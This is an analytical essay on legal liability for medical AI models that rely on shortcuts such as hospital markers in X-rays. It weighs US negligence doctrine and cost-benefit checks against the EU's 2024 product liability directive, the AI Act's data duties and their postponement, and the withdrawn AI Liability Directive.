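External validation would cost $200,000. The developer estimates a 20% chance that the model has such a fault and a 70% chance that validation would reveal it in time to fix it. A full search for unknown shortcuts would then cost $3 million. At that stage, there is a 10% chance that an equally harmful fault remains. The search has only a 10% chance of finding it, since nobody knows what to look for.

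| | External validation | Full search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the check finds it | 70% | 10% |
| Loss if the fault remains | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss that the check prevents | $700,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the check | $200,000 | $3 million |
| Does reasonable care require it? | Yes | No |

The developer should pay for validation but not for the full search. The formula applies to each precaution separately, so the developer could not defend skipping validation by arguing that the full search would be unaffordable.

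The developer would not owe external validation if the chance of a fault were below about 6%, or if the model had few users. If one small hospital used it on only 5,000 patients, for example, the possible loss would be $250,000, and validation would prevent an expected loss of $35,000, far less than it costs. The developer would still owe some cheaper checks. Two days spent looking through the images might cost $2,000 and have a 30% chance of revealing the fault, which would prevent an expected loss of $15,000.

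Wider use strengthens the case for the full search. If hospitals used the model on 6 million patients, the possible loss would be $300 million, and the search would prevent an expected $3 million of that loss, exactly what it costs. With more patients, the formula would favour the search. This reasoning could apply to a frontier model that answers medical questions from many millions of people, although a full search of such a model would cost far more and might be even less likely to succeed.

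Real developers do not know these probabilities, and juries rarely do such calculations. But published failures make the estimates less arbitrary. After Zech's study, a developer who trained a model on data from hospitals with very different disease rates could not plausibly have assumed a near-zero chance that the model relied on the hospital.

### What an injured patient would have to prove

A patient who showed that the developer should have checked would still have to prove the rest of the negligence claim. The developer might first deny that it owed the patient any duty. The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* gives this defence some support. Joshua Sampson, 29, visited a clinic for a heart evaluation because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran up to 31 tests under a programme licensed from HeartWise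 and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal. His left ventricular ultrasound came back within the normal range. Less than three weeks after a nurse practitioner went through the report with him, he collapsed and died, and a private autopsy found a congenital heart condition.

The Alabama Supreme Court upheld judgment for HeartWise on the negligence claim for several reasons. In *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the lawyers Black, Iliadis and colleagues (2026) highlight the court's holding that HeartWise owed no duty of care in interpreting scans or making diagnoses, because the licence left final responsibility for both with the clinic.

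A patient harmed by an X-ray model could argue that the HeartWise case was different. HeartWise's software applied fixed rules to measurements, and one of the clinic's doctors did not believe the company ever received the ultrasound images. An X-ray model analyses the image itself. A licence can sensibly leave the diagnosis to a doctor, but the doctor has no practical way to find out that the model relies on a metal marker. The patient also did not sign the licence. According to Choi, modern courts usually define duty broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others.

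Licence terms may also fail to protect a developer from liability for its own advertising. The Alabama Supreme Court allowed a fraud claim against HeartWise to continue because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on what the company said about its programme. A developer who advertises 93% accuracy without mentioning that the figure comes from familiar hospitals takes a similar risk.

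The patient must also prove that the illegitimate feature changed this particular result, and average figures may not be enough. Suppose a faulty model misses 25 of every 100 ill patients, and a sound one would have missed 15 of those 25 anyway. The fault then accounts for only 10 of the 25 errors, or 40%, but a civil claimant normally has to show that the fault more likely than not caused the error. A paired-input test can provide the missing proof. If the model's answer changes from "healthy" to "ill" when an expert removes the tag from the patient's own X-ray, the tag changed the result. A scanner's traces are harder to remove than a tag.

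Besides proving what the tag did, the patient has to show that a reasonable check would have found the fault and that the developer would have responded, because the developer's carelessness was its failure to check. *Bolitho* helps the patient if the developer says it would have released the model anyway. In that case, the House of Lords accepted that a defendant cannot escape liability by claiming that it would have committed a second careless act. The patient must also show that earlier treatment would have helped. In *Gates*, the clinic blamed part of the patient's blindness on an untreatable nerve disease, and the experts disagreed.

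A developer can also blame the doctor who accepted the wrong answer. An unforeseeable act by someone else can break the chain of causation, and Choi considers it uncertain how courts will treat a doctor's accidental mistake in relying on a diagnostic tool. The best reply is that hospitals buy such tools for doctors to rely on. Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors did little to correct the scores from the cost-prediction software, so a developer can hardly call such reliance unforeseeable. A doctor who ignored an obvious shadow on the lungs may share the blame, and a court can divide responsibility between the doctor and the developer. The defence is stronger when a doctor should recognise the error, such as a low risk score for a pneumonia patient with asthma.

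Finally, the patient needs evidence that the developer holds. American courts can order a company to hand over relevant documents and let an expert examine its product, with restrictions to protect trade secrets. The patient usually has to describe a plausible claim before then, and the developer may have replaced the model in the meantime, so it would be important to ask promptly that the old version, the patient's image and the test records be preserved. The expert may not need to see inside the model, since paired-input tests require only the ability to run it. Kamran and colleagues did not need the sepsis model's formula to show that its alerts came late. But an expert's time is expensive, and a patient with a modest injury may not find a lawyer willing to pay for it.

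### AI negligence cases in late 2026

No court appears to have ruled on whether a developer is negligent if its model relies on an illegitimate feature. Trial rulings and settlements often go unpublished, so such a dispute may have gone unnoticed. Black and colleagues report little case law even on the more basic questions of duty, causation and how to divide blame when patients sue over AI tools. They find no clear framework for claims against developers.

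The best-known AI cases concern other dangers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a family sued over the death of a teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed important claims to continue, rejecting at that stage the argument that the chatbot's output was categorically protected speech. Reports in January 2026 described a settlement of this and related cases. Hurwitz and Lu warn that early settlements may slow the law's development, even if they prompt companies to change their products.

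Developers have to predict how judges will extend cases about tugboats, glaucoma and licence terms to software. The older cases give reasonable guidance about breach, because courts have often decided whether a defendant should have taken a precaution that was available but not customary. They give less guidance about causation when a model, a hospital and a doctor all contributed to the same mistake.

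### Should the law require a check?

Developers are usually the only people who can inspect the training data, test the model before release and correct it. They may not profit from doing so, because a careful developer could lose sales to a careless one whose model has better reported performance. Liability would give the careless developer a reason to check as well. Choi favours negligence over rules based only on the finished technology mainly because negligence focuses on the decisions people made while building the model.

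A duty of reasonable care already takes cost into account, so cost is a weak objection to it, though a good one to an unlimited duty. Producing separate results for each hospital costs almost nothing. A small company that cannot afford external validation could limit its model to the hospitals where it ran tests, or warn buyers that the model is untested elsewhere.

Delay adds to the cost of checking, because a useful model helps nobody while the developer is still checking it. Suppose the X-ray model in the invented example would help doctors find three ill patients a month whom they would otherwise miss. A two-month delay would add $300,000 to the cost of external validation, bringing the total to $500,000, which is still less than the $700,000 that validation would save. A four-month delay would raise the total to $800,000, more than validation would save. The developer can often avoid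 this choice by running the model silently at new hospitals while other preparations continue, with staff recording its answers but not acting on them.

Box-ticking is the most serious of these objections. If a statute required developers to "explain" their models, many would file a few maps with the lungs highlighted. Choi criticises the general AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, for a similar weakness. The framework lists broad principles such as fairness and explainability, but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. A negligence claim is harder to defend with paperwork, because the patient's expert can ask what the developer did about the results. However, a developer may not learn exactly what the law required until after someone has been hurt.

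Ramakrishnan raises the further worry that liability gives developers a reason to stay ignorant. This is a real danger when courts hold developers liable only for problems they knew about. A duty to check reduces the danger by making developers liable for choosing not to look. The duty would have to be specific enough for developers to see that looking is safer. Courts could help by treating a developer who investigated honestly but missed an obscure shortcut more leniently than one who did not investigate.

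Even a well-designed duty would leave some patients without compensation. A developer might run every reasonable check, miss a faint pattern common to all hospitals, and owe nothing to the patients it harmed. Hawthorne raises the same problem for AI agents in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asking whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

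## The European Union's strict liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. A developer may therefore soon have to compensate an injured patient even if it ran every reasonable check. The directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new rules apply to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026.

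Under the recitals to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which explain the law's rules and guide courts but do not bind them, AI developers count as manufacturers. This applies whether a hospital installs their software or uses it over the internet. A company that sells another developer's AI under its own name is also a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns businesses that sell AI agents. Developers of free, open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

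### When a model counts as defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than EU or national law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, rather than what a particular patient hopes for. They consider how the manufacturer presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it. If a product is meant to prevent harm, they also consider whether it failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a model meant to detect pneumonia is arguably similar.

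A missed pneumonia does not by itself make the model defective, because nobody can expect a model to find every case. If a model misses 15% of ill patients at every hospital and its developer reports this accurately, the public might reasonably expect no better. But if it misses 15% at the hospitals that supplied the training images and 50% everywhere else, and the developer sold it for general use, it is much less safe than buyers and patients had reason to expect. The cause of the errors therefore matters even though liability does not depend on how careful the developer was, because evidence that the model relies on a hospital's marker would show that a miss was more than the occasional error of a sound product.

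Under the recitals, a warning also cannot make a defective product safe, even if it lists everything that might go wrong. A developer could still define a narrower purpose, for instance by selling the model only to hospitals where it ran tests, because courts consider the intended use.

A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule suits software well because every copy of a version is identical. Once one patient has proved that a model relies on a marker, the next patient should have much less to prove.

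### An X-ray model sold in January 2027

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a pneumonia model on X-rays from two hospitals. One treats much sicker patients and places a distinctive metal marker beside them. In January 2027, the company sells the model to a third hospital, which uses a different marker. The model clears a woman whose pneumonia is visible on the X-ray, and a busy radiologist accepts the result. She goes home and later spends three weeks in intensive care. Her country has already written the directive into national law.

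The claimant must prove that she suffered harm, that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

The patient must make her claim plausible before she can get the developer's evidence. A second radiologist's opinion, a record of the model's answer and the published research on hospital markers might be enough. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets. Under the recitals, the developer may also have to compile existing evidence into new documents. She would want to know which hospitals supplied the images, what share of their patients were ill, how accurate the model was at each hospital and whether other customers had complained.

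A developer that never tested the markers has no such tests to disclose, and the directive does not clearly oblige it to run new ones for the patient. The hospital may be more helpful because it still has the model and the X-ray. An expert could add the training hospital's marker to the image and see whether the model's answer changes to "ill".

A court must presume that the model was defective in any of these situations:

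- The developer fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The patient shows that the model breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.
- The patient faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, even after disclosure, but shows that a defect is likely.

The third would rarely help with a missed pneumonia, because a sound model also misses some cases. The recitals' example is an exploding glass bottle. The fourth is more promising, because the recitals list machine learning among the technologies that can make proof too difficult, and the patient does not have to explain how the model works. The directive gives no percentage for "likely", but poor results at every hospital without the marker would be good evidence.

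The directive also makes causation easier for her to prove. In an ordinary negligence claim, she could lose if the defect explained less than half of the model's errors. Under the directive, once she proves the defect, the court presumes that it caused her harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm. They probably do typically cause missed diagnoses.

The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. For example, it could add the marker to her X-ray and run the model again. If the output were still "healthy", that would be some evidence that the missing marker made no difference.

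The developer cannot avoid or reduce its liability to the patient by relying on the radiologist's mistake or on a licence that leaves the final diagnosis to the hospital, though either defence might work in a negligence claim. It may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. If the developer is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

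### The state-of-knowledge defence

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers often call this the development risk defence. Under the recitals, the state of knowledge is judged by "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", regardless of what the manufacturer knew.

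The 1985 directive had a similar defence. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that advanced knowledge counts against a manufacturer only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. The court's adviser had given an example of inaccessible knowledge: research published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria. The study by Zech and colleagues would not count as inaccessible, since a leading medical journal published it in English in 2018.

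The defence depends on whether the defect *could* be discovered, so the developer should not succeed if it argues that nobody could have known about the defect because nobody had studied its model before January 2027. Researchers had been comparing results between hospitals since 2018 and swapping markers between images since 2020. Either method would probably have revealed the defect.

Other faults are harder to classify.

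| Fault in a model sold in January 2027 | Was there a way to discover it? | Likely result of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on one hospital's marker | Yes, by comparing hospitals or moving the marker | Fails |
| Works worse for women because it relies on the patient's sex | Yes, if the developer knows each patient's sex | Probably fails |
| Relies on a faint pattern common to every hospital, which nobody has suspected | No reliable method | May succeed |

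This is a stricter test than reasonable care. A court in a negligence case would probably forgive a developer for not using a statistical method as new as OSCAR. Under the directive, OSCAR is part of the accessible knowledge even if few developers use it. The directive also does not mention the cost of discovering the defect. Under the Hand formula, a developer could reasonably skip a very expensive search that had a small chance of finding a fault, but it is unclear whether that fault "could be discovered" within the meaning of the directive. The developer has to prove that it could not, so the patient gets the benefit of any doubt.

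The defence also removes much of developers' incentive to stay ignorant. A developer that never investigated has less to disclose, but it cannot escape liability by pleading ignorance.

Knowledge that emerges after the sale may also count against a developer, because the defence refers to the period in which the product remains under the manufacturer's control. That period lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If researchers published a way to detect the faint pattern in 2028 and a patient was injured in 2029, a developer that could still update its model would have trouble relying on what was known in January 2027.

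Member states may deny the defence altogether. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the 1985 directive, and states may keep such rules if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. New exceptions to the defence must be limited to specific kinds of product and serve the public interest. A government could therefore propose one for diagnostic AI on public health grounds.

### Harms that the directive leaves out

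The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Lost wages count if they result from an injury, but financial loss on its own does not. The recitals also exclude discrimination and invasions of privacy unless they lead to a covered harm.

A person whom a model wrongly refuses a loan or a job therefore has no claim under the directive for the refusal. If an EU hospital used software similar to the American cost-prediction software, a patient ranked too low would have no claim for the unequal treatment alone, but might have one if their health deteriorated for lack of extra care.

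Language models raise a further problem, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. A hospital's diagnostic software is clearly a product, even if it contains a general-purpose model. If a defect in the model makes the software unsafe, the patient can claim against both the software's manufacturer and the model's developer. The developer can avoid liability if it proves that the fault came from the manufacturer's design or instructions. It is less clear whether a wrong medical answer from a general chatbot is a software defect or just bad information.

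A patient has three years to bring a claim from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the responsible company. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### What the AI Act will require

The second presumption of defect depends on mandatory safety rules. The most relevant ones may eventually come from the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation that applies directly to companies. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they belong to a regulated class of products. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that these include AI systems that are themselves medical devices and need an outside assessment.

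Article 10 requires the training and test data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the setting in which people will use the system. The developer has to record where the data came from and state its assumptions about what the data measure. The developer must also look for biases that could endanger health or safety or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. Under Article 15, the system must be suitably accurate and robust throughout its life, and the developer must declare its accuracy in the instructions.

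These duties come close to requiring a check for illegitimate features. A developer that wrote down what its data measured would have had to notice that it was using cost as a proxy for need, and one that considered where its system would be used would have had to ask whether other hospitals used the same markers. But neither article explicitly requires developers to explain why a variable predicts the outcome, so a sepsis model that used antibiotic orders might still comply with both.

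In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties. The delay is 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for regulated products, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says changes were needed partly because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
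|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The same amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other kinds of AI. A hospital could then, under strict safeguards, look for the sort of racial gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

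The AI Act's high-risk duties come too late to support a presumption of defect for an X-ray model sold in January 2027. The patient could instead rely on medical device law, which already requires software to perform reliably for its intended use and its developer to validate it. If she proved that the developer had broken a requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court would presume that the software was defective. Compliance would not create a presumption that the software was free of defects, and it would excuse the developer only if obeying the law was what made the product defective.

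The AI Act's duties may never apply directly to X-ray models. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where few of its provisions would apply. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* adds that the Commission could later restore some of the requirements. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026. That day, TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Medical technology companies have long complained about following two overlapping sets of rules.

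### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring claims based on fault, including people refused a job or a loan. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. One of the Commission's examples was a job applicant who had suffered discrimination. The applicant would still have had to establish fault, so the proposal was much weaker than strict liability.

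The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so although the AI Act will require lenders to look for bias from December 2027, a rejected borrower will have to seek compensation under other laws, such as national rules on discrimination. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 where Socialist and Green members called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. That answer is weak on compensation, because regulators can fine a company under the Act without the borrower receiving anything. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei also discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal.

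### National laws on the eve of the deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the product liability directive into national law, and some will be late. About a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss describes uneven progress in central and south-eastern Europe and expects procedures to differ between countries. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, as CMS notes in *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

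A delay could matter a great deal to the patient in the example, because a directive does not by itself give her a claim against a private company. If her country had not yet adopted the rules, a judge would have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but might be unable to apply it to software. She might then have to sue the state for missing the deadline.

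### Better checks or higher costs?

The EU's lawmakers expect the reform to benefit both sides. According to the recitals, it should give businesses more legal certainty and encourage the use of new technologies, including AI. Supporters of strict liability also expect it to make companies more careful. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would naturally blame the manufacturer. She was arguing for a broader AI liability law, but the comparison also fits this directive.

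Others emphasise the directive's burden. Covington (2025) expects it to lead to more claims. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, thinks the directive matters more than the AI Act to small firms that build software. Much of the industry's criticism concerns regulation in general, so it is little evidence of what this directive will cost.

The invented figures from the negligence example show the two effects separately. For a model used on 100,000 patients, external validation cost $200,000 and reduced expected harm from $1 million to $300,000. If every injured patient receives compensation, the developer's expected costs are as follows.

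| | Without validation | With validation |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | $0 | $200,000 |
| Expected compensation | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Total per patient | $10 | $5 |

Strict liability and negligence both give this developer a clear reason to validate. Under negligence, though, a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing for a fault that validation missed, and would spend only $2 per patient. Under strict liability it would pay $3 more, which it may pass on to hospitals. Without the directive, the injured patients would bear that $300,000 themselves, so shifting it to the developer adds nothing to the total cost to society, though lawyers' and insurers' fees would.

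The incentive depends on patients making claims. If only one in ten injured patients received compensation, validation would cost the developer $200,000 and save it $70,000 in payments. Validation would save money overall only if at least 29% of them were compensated. Many patients never learn that a model misread their X-ray, and the directive's disclosure rules help only those who already suspect it. Strict liability alone may therefore produce fewer checks than its supporters hope, particularly for faults that cause scattered injuries.

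Developers will eventually see which faults judges considered discoverable, because member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. Those judgments will take years to arrive. By 9 December 2030, the Commission must also report on the directive's costs and benefits and on whether companies can get insurance.
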